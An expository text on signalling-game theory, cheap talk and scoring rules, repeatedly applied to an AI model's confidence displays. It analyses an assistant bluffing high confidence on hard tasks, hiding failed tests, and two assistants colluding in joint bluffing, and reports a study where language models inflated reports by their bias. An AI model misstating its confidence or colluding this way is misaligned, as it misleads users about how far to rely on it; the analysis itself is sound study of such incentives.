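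The criterion favours a pooling equilibrium here, but in Spence's two-group example it leaves only the least-cost separating equilibrium. An unproductive worker would lose by acquiring more than 1 unit of education, even if the employer then took him for productive. The employer must therefore conclude that a worker with 1.2 units is productive, so nobody would acquire 1.5. Pooling also fails. If everyone skips education and earns 1.5, a productive worker can acquire 0.6 units and get 1.7, net of the cost of education, once the employer recognises him. An unproductive worker who did the same would get at most 1.4.

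The same argument applies to a confidence display that users have stopped believing. Suppose the assistant in the delegation example must pay a fine of 5 to a third party whenever it displays "high", the user delegates and the task fails. After the expected fine, a delegated task marked "high" is worth 0.5 to the assistant if it is easy and −2 if it is hard, so honest displays are now an equilibrium. But in another equilibrium, the assistant always displays "low" and the user does all the work herself, because she would dismiss "high" as a bluff. The intuitive criterion rules out this second equilibrium. Bluffing on a hard task would lose the assistant money even if the user delegated, so a user who knew about the fine should conclude that "high" means an easy task.

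### Divinity and D1

With three or more types, the intuitive criterion may not rule out pooling equilibria. Suppose there are equal numbers of workers with productivities 1, 2 and 3, and education still costs each of them its amount divided by his productivity. In one equilibrium, the lower two types get no education and earn 1.5, while the highest type acquires 3 units, earns 3 and keeps 2. A worker of productivity 2 might try to stand out by acquiring 0.6 units. But a worker of productivity 1 would also gain from acquiring 0.6 units if the employer mistook him for the highest type, so the criterion allows the employer to believe that anyone with 0.6 units has productivity 1. Above 1.5 units, the criterion rules out that belief, but a worker of productivity 2 can count on a wage of only 2, which leaves him with less than 1.25 after the cost of education, compared with the 1.5 he gets in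 equilibrium.

Condition D1, another restriction in Cho and Kreps's paper, compares how favourable a response each type would need to make deviating worthwhile. At 0.6 units, a worker of productivity 1 needs a wage of 2.1 to be as well off as in equilibrium, a worker of productivity 2 needs 1.8, and a worker of productivity 3 needs 2.2. A wage of 1.9 would tempt only the worker of productivity 2, and any wage that would tempt the others would also tempt him, so D1 requires the employer to attribute 0.6 units entirely to him. She then pays him 2, he keeps 1.7 instead of 1.5, and the equilibrium fails.

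In general, let D(s, t) be the set of responses to s that would leave type t at least as well off as in equilibrium. The refinements differ in what the receiver must believe when this set is smaller for one type than for another. In Sobel's formulation:

- The intuitive criterion requires μ(t | s) = 0 only if D(s, t) is empty and the set for some other type is not.
- Divinity, which Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, introduced, applies whenever D(s, t) lies strictly inside D(s, t′). It requires μ(t′ | s) / μ(t | s) ≥ p(t′) / p(t), so the signal can't make the more willing type t′ relatively less likely than before.
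- D1 applies in the same cases as divinity but requires μ(t | s) = 0.

Banks and Sobel proved that divine equilibria exist by relating them to strategic stability, an earlier and more demanding concept due to Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Roughly, a set of equilibria is stable if some equilibrium remains close to it whatever small mistakes the players make. Cho and Sobel later found that D1, which is much easier to check, picks out the same outcomes as stability in almost all finite signalling games in which every type ranks the receiver's responses in the same order.

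Cho and Sobel's result that types pool only at the maximum signal relies on D1. Under single-crossing, the highest type in any lower pool needs the smallest improvement in the receiver's response to gain from sending a slightly higher signal, so under D1 the receiver cannot attribute that signal to any other type in the pool. D1 also eliminates separating equilibria in which some type signals more than it needs to, because that type could send a slightly lower signal without worsening the receiver's belief about it. If the maximum signal is costly enough, only the least-cost separating equilibrium remains, however many types there are.

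This argument requires signals and responses that can vary by small steps. Cho and Sobel showed that several equilibria can pass D1 without this condition. Suppose workers in Spence's two-group example can acquire either no education or exactly 1.5 units, and half of them are productive. If nobody acquires education, everyone earns 1.5. A productive worker who acquired it would keep only 1.25 after the cost of education, even if the employer recognised him as productive, so this pooling equilibrium passes D1. The separating equilibrium also passes, as does a third in which one in three productive workers skips education.

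Confidence displays often have only a few labels, and the user often either relies on the answer or doesn't. Keep the fine of 5, but suppose that only one task in ten is hard. The assistant then succeeds 85% of the time, so the user would delegate everything even without a display. In one equilibrium, the assistant always displays "low" and the user delegates whatever it displays. The assistant earns 1 per task, and no response to "high" could give it more, so D1 does not eliminate this equilibrium. Honest displays are also an equilibrium. The user prefers honest displays because they give her 7.8 per task instead of 7.5, but the assistant prefers the first equilibrium because it avoids the fine. Refinements of off-path beliefs can't determine which of the two will occur.

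### When low types are rare

The least-cost separating equilibrium depends on which types exist, not on how common they are. In Spence's example, productive workers spend 0.5 on education and keep 1.5, whether half the workforce is unproductive or only one worker in a million is. If there were no unproductive workers, the productive ones would keep 2. Sobel calls this property unreasonable, and Cho and Sobel warned in their original paper that adding a small chance of some new type can change the prediction dramatically.

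*Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) gives a starker example. Unproductive consultants produce 100 and productive ones produce 200, but signalling costs the productive ones only slightly less than it costs the unproductive ones. Separation leaves everyone with about 100, because the productive consultants spend almost all of their extra 100 on signalling. If one consultant in 100 is unproductive, everyone would earn 199 without signalling.

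The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected to the reasoning that eliminates pooling in such cases. Suppose that 1% of the workers in Spence's example are unproductive and nobody gets an education, so everyone earns 1.99. An unproductive worker would lose by acquiring 0.015 units of education even if the employer then paid him 2, while a productive worker would gain slightly. The intuitive criterion therefore requires the employer to pay 2 for 0.015 units, and pooling fails. But if she expects productive workers to acquire 0.015 units, she should conclude that workers with no education are unproductive and pay them 1. Unproductive workers would then want the 0.015 units too, and having them would no longer show that a worker is productive. Under the criterion, the employer revises her belief about the unused signal but not her belief about the used one. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*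 (Zeng, 2025) recounts that Cho and Kreps discussed this objection and conceded that their criterion "is not completely intuitive".

One reply is that productive workers need not all deviate at once. If only a few try 0.015 units, nearly all the workers without education are still productive, and the employer has no reason to cut their wage. This reply is plausible if unused signals occasionally appear, as they do in models of learning. It rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but separation is still just as wasteful when almost everyone is productive.

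Several refinements avoid selecting separation in these cases, though each has a drawback. Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry proposed in 1986 that the receiver could attribute a deviation to a whole group of types, provided that its members and nobody else would gain if the receiver believed that exactly this group had sent the signal. When low types are rare, both types could then deviate to a low-effort signal. But Cai and colleagues note that often no equilibrium passes this test, especially when there are many types. Their weaker version considers only groups of types whose equilibrium signals are next to the unused one. In Spence's two-group example, separation passes if at least half the workers are unproductive. With fewer, no equilibrium passes, including pooling.

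George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proposed a different refinement, undefeated equilibrium, in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). The receiver interprets an unused signal by looking at another equilibrium in which some types send it. If those types prefer that other equilibrium, it can defeat the first. Pooling can therefore defeat separation when low types are rare. Sobel notes that neither this concept nor Grossman and Perry's guarantees that any equilibrium will survive. According to Zeng, undefeated equilibrium typically leaves more than one in games like Spence's.

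Zeng's own criterion, persuasiveness, gives a unique outcome in such games. It depends on which types would prefer an alternative equilibrium, and whether their departure would make the remaining types follow. It selects the outcome that gives the highest type the highest payoff. In Spence's example, that is pooling without education if fewer than half the workers are unproductive, and least-cost separation if more than half are. In less regular games, however, the comparison can be circular, with each equilibrium more persuasive than the next and none more persuasive than all the others.

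### Players who learn from experience

Refinements assume that players reason about signals they have never seen. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, instead let players learn from experience. In their introductory example, the sender is equally likely to be a high or a low type and chooses In or Out. Out gives both players 0. After In, the receiver chooses Up, which gives the high type 2 and the low type 1, or Down, which gives them −2 and −3. She prefers Up if the chance that she faces the high type is above one third. In one equilibrium, both types choose Out because she would take In as a sign of the low type and respond with Down. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, since either type would gain from In if she chose Up. It fails D1, because the high type always gets 1 more from In than the low type does.

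Now suppose the players meet repeatedly, don't know how the others behave, and learn only from what happens to them. In Fudenberg and He's numerical example, the receiver at first expects the low type to choose In three times as often as the high type, and both types think Down is slightly more likely than Up. Senders who care only about the current round choose Out, so they learn nothing and keep choosing Out. Patient senders try In, because a good response would benefit them in every later round. The high type has more to gain, so it keeps trying In for at least as long as the low type. The receiver eventually learns that In comes from the high type often enough to justify Up. This happens if the players value each round at least 92% as much as the one before.

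Fudenberg and He extend this result to large populations in which strangers meet at random and newcomers replace those who leave. Suppose that whenever a signal is at least as good as any other for one type, it is strictly best for a second type. The second type will then experiment with it at least as often, so receivers who see it should not consider the second type less likely, relative to the first, than they did beforehand. In the breakfast game, strong men try beer at least as often as weak men, so a stranger who sees someone drink beer has no reason to think him weaker than average. Learning by patient players therefore rules out the quiche equilibrium.

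In a companion paper, *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017), Fudenberg and He assume that players also know each other's payoffs. Under this assumption, every outcome that patient learning can produce passes the intuitive criterion. Wolitzky adds that a later learning model by Daniel Clark and Fudenberg leads to the same outcomes as D1 in games where all types value the receiver's responses equally, as Spence's workers value wages. He notes that Stiglitz's objection doesn't apply to these models because experimenting senders actually send the unusual signals.

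The models also require receivers to learn the sender's type afterwards. Fudenberg and He note that many more outcomes can persist if the receiver observes neither the sender's type nor her own payoff. A user who never discovers whether an answer was right is in that position. She also could not learn what an unused confidence label means unless the assistant sometimes showed it.

The equilibrium can also depend on whether the receiver must make an effort to observe the signal, as she must in a model by Tommaso Denti that Wolitzky describes. Even if the effort is small, the quiche equilibrium fails because, if everyone ate quiche, the stranger would not bother to check for beer drinkers, so she couldn't carry out her threat to fight them. Everyone drinking beer is not an equilibrium either, because she wouldn't check then, and weak men would go back to quiche. When checking takes little effort,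 just enough weak men eat quiche to make checking worthwhile for her, and their number approaches zero as the effort does. Similarly, a user may stop reading a display that always shows "high", and the assistant could then show anything.

Simpler learners can establish a code without any theory of the other player. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied Lewis's games, such as the one with the lanterns, where both players want the same result. The learning rule can be described with urns. The sender has an urn for each state of the world, containing coloured balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls that stand for acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. If the act fits the state, both put their ball back with another of the same colour, which makes those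 choices more likely in future. Otherwise they only put the ball back.

Argiento and others proved earlier that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, the players eventually reach a perfect code. Hu and colleagues found that in larger games the success rate still rises on average and settles down, but the players can get stuck with a code in which one signal covers several states while another state uses several signals. One of their examples is 80% as effective as a perfect code. That can happen with five states and five signals if two states share a signal, a third state uses two signals, and the other two have one each. Such a code is only partially separating, even though neither player has any reason to mislead the other.

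### Laboratory tests

Experiments with people have given the intuitive criterion mixed support. *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) reports that Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter tested a series of increasingly strict refinements in 1994 and found support for the criterion. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt also examined its predictions, in experiments published in 1992 and 1993. Schmidt and Buell read this research, including later work on how behaviour changes over repeated play, as showing that the criterion doesn't explain all the equilibria people settle into.

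Banks and colleagues tested a series of refinements based on which types could gain from a deviation. Schmidt and Buell compared the intuitive criterion with undefeated equilibrium, which they believed nobody had tested in a laboratory. One participant played a firm that knew whether demand for its product would be big or small and chose how many stores to open. Another played an investor who saw the number of stores and valued the firm as big, small or a weighted average of the two. The firm's payoff depended on this valuation and its long-run profit, and the investor's payoff depended on how accurate the valuation was. From 4,752 candidate scenarios, Schmidt and Buell used ones with several equilibria in which the two refinements made different predictions. The intuitive criterion predicted that a firm with big demand would open extra stores to prove it. Undefeated equilibrium predicted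 that both kinds of firm would open the same number if that left both better off.

Undefeated equilibrium predicted the participants' choices better, especially among those who reported understanding the game well. Firms that followed it also received higher payoffs from investors. Schmidt and Buell suggest that it may appeal to managers because it amounts to a simple rule, which is to make the choice that would be best if investors' beliefs stayed as they are, provided it beats paying to stand out. But participants' choices also shifted with the prices in the scenario, and neither refinement can explain that. The success of undefeated equilibrium fits the objection about rare low types, since people seem reluctant to pay for separation when pooling would leave every type better off. Theorists had mostly chosen the other refinement. By the end of 2013, Google Scholar listed 2,630 citations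 of Cho and Kreps's paper and 230 of the paper that introduced undefeated equilibrium.

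## Messages that cost nothing and claims that can be checked

Refinements such as D1 depend on some types having more to gain than others from an unusual signal, so they don't help when signals cost nothing. Economists call costless messages that nobody can check "cheap talk". Sobel defines a cheap-talk game as one in which payoffs depend on the type and the receiver's action but not on the signal. A confidence display without penalties fits this definition because the assistant earns the same fee for a delegated task whatever confidence it displayed.

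Even when the players want the same thing, every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message is unrelated to the type and the receiver ignores it. If Paul Revere ignores the lanterns, the sexton may as well hang them at random, and if the sexton hangs them at random, Revere is right to ignore them. Restrictions on off-path beliefs can't rule this out, because an assistant could babble by tossing a coin between "high" and "low", which leaves no unused label for the restrictions to apply to.

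### When every type wants the same response

If all types rank the receiver's actions in the same order, her action in equilibrium doesn't depend on the sender's type. If two messages led to different responses, every type would send the one with the better response, and nobody would send the other. A job applicant who could only talk about his productivity would always claim to be highly productive, so every applicant would get the same wage.

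This is why the assistant with the flat fee can't inform the user by displaying "high" or "low", percentages, or carefully worded hedges. All the displays it uses must lead to delegation equally often, or it would drop the less successful ones. If the user sometimes delegated, she would therefore have to believe after every display that the task had at least a 0.6 probability of being easy. But her beliefs after the displays must average to her prior of 0.5, so she never delegates.

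The assistant can do better if it compares tasks instead of rating each separately. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that, under some conditions, a sender can credibly rank several items even though it could not credibly rate any of them. Suppose the user brings two tasks at a time, and the assistant tells her which one it is more likely to get right, choosing at random if they are equally hard. The task it names is easy unless both are hard, so it is easy with probability 0.75. She delegates that task, which is worth 6.75 to her on average, and does the other herself. The assistant earns the same fee whichever task it names, so it has no reason to mislead her. She averages 6.375 per task, compared with 6 without the ranking and 7 with fully honest displays. However, even a slightly higher fee for one of the tasks would break this arrangement, because the assistant would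 always name that task.

Asking a second assistant could also help if both assistants know whether the task is easy. Suppose the user delegates only when both display "high", and each assistant earns a fee if she does. Neither can then gain by bluffing alone on a hard task, so honest displays are an equilibrium. But both would earn more by bluffing together, and the user could safely rule this out only if the assistants shared no habit of overconfidence.

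### When the sender wants slightly too much reliance

Free messages can carry information if different types want different responses. Suppose the assistant loses 2 if a delegated task fails, whatever it displayed. Delegation is then worth 1 − 2(1 − q) to it, where q is its chance of success, so it gains from delegation if q is above 0.5. The user's threshold for delegating is still 0.7. If q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the assistant can display "high" above 0.5 and "low" below it. The average chance of success is then 0.75 after "high" and 0.25 after "low", so the user delegates only after "high".

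An exact percentage would not be credible, because if the user believed it, an assistant with a 55% chance of success would display 75% to get the task. The two labels are credible because the user can't use them to pick out the tasks between 50% and 70%, which she would prefer to keep. They also work only if the assistant's interests are fairly close to the user's. If the assistant lost only 1.5 from a failure, it would want every task above 33%. The average chance of success on tasks labelled "high" would then be 67%, below the user's 70% threshold, and she would ignore the display.

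Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a receiver who can adjust her response by small steps, such as a user deciding how much of a long answer to accept without checking. Let t be the assistant's chance of being right, again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let a be how far the user relies on it. In the standard example, the user wants a to equal t, and the assistant wants a to be higher than t by a fixed amount b, called its bias. The user's payoff is −(a − t)² and the assistant's is −(a − t − b)².

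Exact figures fail here too. If the user believed them, the assistant would display t + b. If she learned to subtract b, it would display t + 2b, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains its type. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it.)

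The positions of the boundaries follow from the assistant's incentives. When the user learns that t lies between tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ, her best response is the midpoint, aⱼ = (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2. An assistant exactly at the boundary tⱼ must be indifferent between the labels on either side. If it preferred the upper one, assistants slightly below the boundary would prefer it too and would misreport. Its ideal response, tⱼ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

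tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2 = (tⱼ₋₁ + 2tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/4.

Rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

N(N − 1) < 1/(2b).

For a bias of 0.04, the right-hand side is 12.5. Four intervals are possible, because 4 × 3 = 12, but five are not, because 5 × 4 = 20. With four, the lowest interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and the others have lengths 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries are 0.010, 0.180 and 0.510, and the user responds to the four labels with 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. An assistant with a 51% chance of being right would ideally want a response of 0.55, which is halfway between the top two responses.

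| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

A few coarse labels can help the user a lot. At a bias of 0.04, four labels remove about 84% of the loss she would suffer without any information. But the labels are finest at low probabilities, and someone deciding whether to rely on an answer usually needs finer distinctions at high ones. The assistant can credibly distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance, while its top label covers everything from 51% to 100%.

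This also makes the assistant worse off. Its average loss is 0.0148 with four labels, but would be only 0.0016 if it always displayed the exact figure and the user believed it. It would therefore gain by committing to honest displays before seeing the task, even though it has an incentive to exaggerate once it has seen the task.

The table shows only the most informative equilibrium for each bias. There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to babbling. Before the type is known, both sides prefer equilibria with more intervals, but this doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate on one. Joseph Farrell proposed rejecting an equilibrium if some group of types could gain by announcing itself and no other type would want to join in. According to Sobel, this test rejects every equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model, because a group at the top of the scale can always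 gain in this way.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel used a weaker condition, that the lowest type should not want to reveal itself. With three intervals and a bias of 0.04, the user responds to the lowest label with 0.087. An assistant with no chance of success would most like a response of 0.04, which is closer to 0 than to 0.087, so it would rather the user knew the truth and responded with 0. With four intervals, the user responds to the lowest label with 0.005, which the assistant prefers to 0. In standard cases, only the equilibrium with the most intervals meets this condition.

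### How people play the game

People tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested a version of the model in the lab. Their 2003 working paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, describes the design. Most participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. He could name one number or, if he wanted to be vague, have the computer choose at random from several. The receiver then picked a number from 1 to 9. She earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if her choice exceeded it by a fixed amount, the bias. No two participants played each other more than once, so they couldn't build reputations.

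The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with the ones that Cai and Wang observed.

| Sender's bias | Secret number and message (predicted, actual) | Message and choice (predicted, actual) | Secret number and choice (predicted, actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
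| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Messages carried less information as the bias increased, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more, and receivers' choices followed the messages more closely, than they would in equilibrium. At a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, the messages still carried some information, but receivers trusted them too much. Receivers averaged 65.8 points, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. Playing 31 rounds at this bias did not noticeably change people's behaviour.

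Cai and Wang attribute the results to differences in how far ahead people think. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe what they read. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed, so he names the number he would like the receiver to choose. A receiver who expects this subtracts the bias. About three quarters of the participants fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. Random pairing often brought together people who misjudged each other, which may be why the extra information in the messages did not always improve receivers' choices. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which human receivers gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too heavily.

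### Language models as advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Four were reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt gave the true number, the model's bias and both players' payoffs, and asked for one short message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. The researchers used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 true numbers for each combination of model, bias and wording. Including later extensions, they collected 39,569 messages. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned from each model's other messages which true numbers went with which messages.

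The researchers measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. At a bias of 0.01, the models averaged 0.96, compared with 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. At 0.12, they averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18. These averages exclude Llama, which often ignored the required format. The models therefore revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as they could in equilibrium. Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

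The messages were highly informative but not literally true. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The program could recover the true number by subtracting the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. A user who took the report at face value would respond exactly as the sender wanted, and at a bias of 0.12 she would rely on it 12 percentage points too much. In Cai and Wang's terms, the models behaved like senders who expect receivers to believe them.

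Lack of ability doesn't fully explain why the models avoided coarse labels. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models almost never did. The researchers' original analysis missed this because their program misread the new message formats, treating the label "Interval 7", for example, as the number 7. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula for the intervals instead of deriving it, since it is standard in textbooks. When the researchers gave an impossibly high number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still regularly stated the correct intervals, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

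Coarse labels would not have helped the models in this experiment. Once the program had learned a model's habits, the model's loss from an informative message was only its bias squared, and its loss from a vague one was larger. Giving the models the number of intervals increased their losses in 29 of 32 cases. The experiment therefore can't show what they would do if vagueness reduced their losses. It also gave them the true number to six decimal places, so it tested how they report information, not whether they can judge their own chance of being right.

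### When silence is bad news

Cheap talk is one of two standard cases in the theory of direct communication. In the other, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Cases where lying is possible but costly fall between the two. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the no-lying case to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than another. The buyer may believe the chart and still wonder what the salesman has left out.

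Grossman and Milgrom showed that such doubts can force a sender to disclose everything. Suppose that an assistant's chance of success is 90%, 80%, 60% or 40%, each equally likely, that it can prove the figure at no cost, and that it wants the user to rely on it as much as possible. If it never disclosed anything, the user would assume the average, 67.5%, so the assistant would disclose a 90% or 80% chance. The user would then take silence to mean 60% or 40%, an average of 50%, so the assistant would disclose 60% as well. Only an assistant with a 40% chance gains nothing from disclosure, so the user can infer its chance from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. It gives the user the same information as costly signalling, without the sender wasting anything on signals.

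Sobel points out that unravelling only requires a sender to be able to prove it is at least as good as it claims. A pianist can demonstrate skill by playing well but can't prove that she isn't capable of playing better. This doesn't prevent unravelling, because no sender in the argument wants to seem worse than it is.

However, the user must know that the assistant has evidence to disclose. Suppose that half the assistants at each of the four levels cannot prove their chance of success. An assistant that can prove a 60% chance may then stay silent and be taken for one that has no proof. The average chance of success among silent assistants is about 62%, so it does better by staying silent than by disclosing. Only the top two levels disclose when they can.

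Unravelling also requires that the receiver can adjust her response in small steps. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, note that when a buyer can only buy or not buy, a seller with a very good product may not mind being confused with a seller whose product is slightly worse, as long as the buyer buys. The same applies to an assistant whose user can only delegate or not delegate. Suppose the assistant again earns a flat fee and its chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it proves only that its chance is "at least 40%", the average is 70%, which just meets the user's threshold. She delegates 60% of her tasks but gets 6 on average, the same as without an assistant. With exact figures, she would delegate only the 30% of tasks above her threshold and average 6.45. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, but the assistant earns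 only half as much.

Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, found that a sender can hide poor cases among good ones more selectively if the receiver has three options. In their example, product quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer wants the basic product if she expects its quality to be at least 0.5, and an add-on as well if she expects at least 0.75. The seller earns 0.5 from the basic product and 1 from the bundle. In his best equilibrium, when quality is either between 0.25 and 0.31 or above 0.69, he says only that it lies in one of those two ranges. This is true, and average quality across them is exactly 0.75, so she buys the bundle. Shishkin and colleagues conclude that a receiver may learn much less from voluntary disclosure than from mandatory full disclosure.

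Even when theory predicts unravelling, real receivers may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers did not treat silence as sufficiently bad news unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted this mistake accurately, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. A company that leaves confidence displays out of its assistant could benefit if users make the same mistake.

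### Making an assistant's confidence checkable

A single outcome can't verify a confidence figure, but the user can sometimes check the answer itself. A coding assistant can supply tests she can run, and a research assistant can link each claim to a passage she can read. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes much less effort than doing the task. In the original delegation example, knowing which tasks are easy raises her average payoff from 6 to 7, so finding out is worth at most 1 per task to her.

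When an answer is hard to check, an independent record of past displays can help show whether a confidence label is accurate. If "90%" is accurate, about 84 to 96 of every 100 answers with that label should be right, and an assistant whose true rate was 70% would almost never reach 84. The record has to include every answer, because otherwise a company could publish only the successes. Even a complete record shows only the average accuracy of answers with that label, so it can't prove that the assistant used the label honestly today.

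An auditor could also check how the assistant produced the figure. Suppose the assistant answers each question 20 times and displays the share of attempts that agree. Anyone with access to the same model could repeat the procedure and detect whether the company had inflated the figure. But agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake 20 times.

To interpret any evidence the assistant provides, the user needs to know what else it could have shown her. A coding assistant that displays three passed tests may have run only those three, or it may have run twenty and left out the failures. If she can see that it ran twenty, she can treat the missing results as a sign that other tests failed.

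## Penalties that make a confidence display credible

A user who can't check an answer before relying on it may still find out later that it was wrong, and a penalty can then make bluffing unprofitable. In the delegation example, a fine of 5 for each delegated task that failed after a "high" display was enough to make honest displays an equilibrium. Other amounts can work too. If the fine is L and the user believes the display, showing "high" is worth 1 − 0.1L to the assistant on an easy task and 1 − 0.6L on a hard one, while showing "low" is worth 0 on either. Honest displays are an equilibrium if

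1 − 0.6L ≤ 0 ≤ 1 − 0.1L,

so L has to lie between about 1.67 and 10. The label itself still costs nothing to show. Single-crossing holds because the expected fine is six times as large on a hard task as on an easy one.

If the fine is below 1.67, the assistant still gains by bluffing on hard tasks, so it always displays "high" and the user ignores the display. A money-back guarantee is too weak for this reason. It amounts to L = 1, which leaves the assistant with an average of 0.4 from each bluff the user believes. If the fine is above 10, the assistant displays "low" even on easy tasks. These limits assume that the user notices every failure. If the user notices only one failure in ten, the fine has to be between 16.7 and 100.

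If the fine goes to the user, it also insures her, and she may then rely on an uninformative display. At L = 1.5, the assistant still marks every task "high", but the user receives an average of 0.525 per task in compensation. Her payoff from delegating everything therefore rises from 5.5 to 6.025, slightly more than the 6 she gets by doing the work herself.

### Matching the fine to the user's threshold

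The assistant's chance of success, q, need not be either 0.9 or 0.4. In general, displaying "high" is worth 1 − L(1 − q) to it, which is positive when

q > 1 − 1/L.

The user wants this cut-off to equal her reliance threshold. For a threshold of 0.7, the fine should be L = 10/3. More generally, if the assistant earns a fee c and the user's reliance threshold is 1 − (e − c)/r, the cut-off equals the threshold when L = cr/(e − c).

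If q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a fine of 10/3 gives her an average payoff of 6.45 per task, the same as exact percentages would, because she has only one decision to make. With a fine of 2, the assistant also displays "high" when q is between 50% and 70%, which lowers her average to 6.25.

A fine that suits one user may not suit another. If a user's threshold is 0.97 because the task is worth 100 to her, the fine would have to be 33.3. A percentage display could serve users with any threshold, but only if the assistant has a reason to state the exact figure.

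### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts under which stating one's true probability maximises the expected payment. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let r be the assistant's stated chance of success, and let x be 1 if it turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. The assistant receives

S = 1 − (r − x)².

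If its true chance of success is p, its expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and reduces the expected score otherwise. The assistant therefore maximizes its expected score only by reporting p, its true chance of success. An assistant with a 40% chance of success has an expected score of 0.76 if it reports 40% and 0.51 if it reports 90%.

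A simpler payment can reward the assistant for overstating its confidence. Suppose the assistant reported confidence r and received r when it was right and 1 − r when it was wrong. With a 60% chance of success, it would expect 0.4 + 0.2r, which increases with r, so it would report 100%.

The quadratic score works because it combines fines for every possible threshold. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, there is a bet that wins 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. The bet is favourable exactly when p, the chance that the answer is right, is above t. Reporting r is equivalent to accepting every bet with t below r. Together, these bets win r − r²/2 if the answer is right and lose r²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling those amounts gives the quadratic score, apart from a payment that doesn't depend on the report. The assistant does best by reporting p, because it would accept some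 unfavourable bets if it overstated p and turn down some favourable ones if it understated it.

The score also rewards discrimination, which here means showing different confidence on easy and hard tasks. In the delegation example, an assistant that displays an accurate 65% on every task has an expected score of 0.7725. An assistant that accurately displays 90% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones has an average expected score of 0.835.

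There are many other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, for example, pays ln r for a right answer and ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer stated with complete certainty brings an infinite loss. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function G, and reporting r when the truth is p costs

D(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

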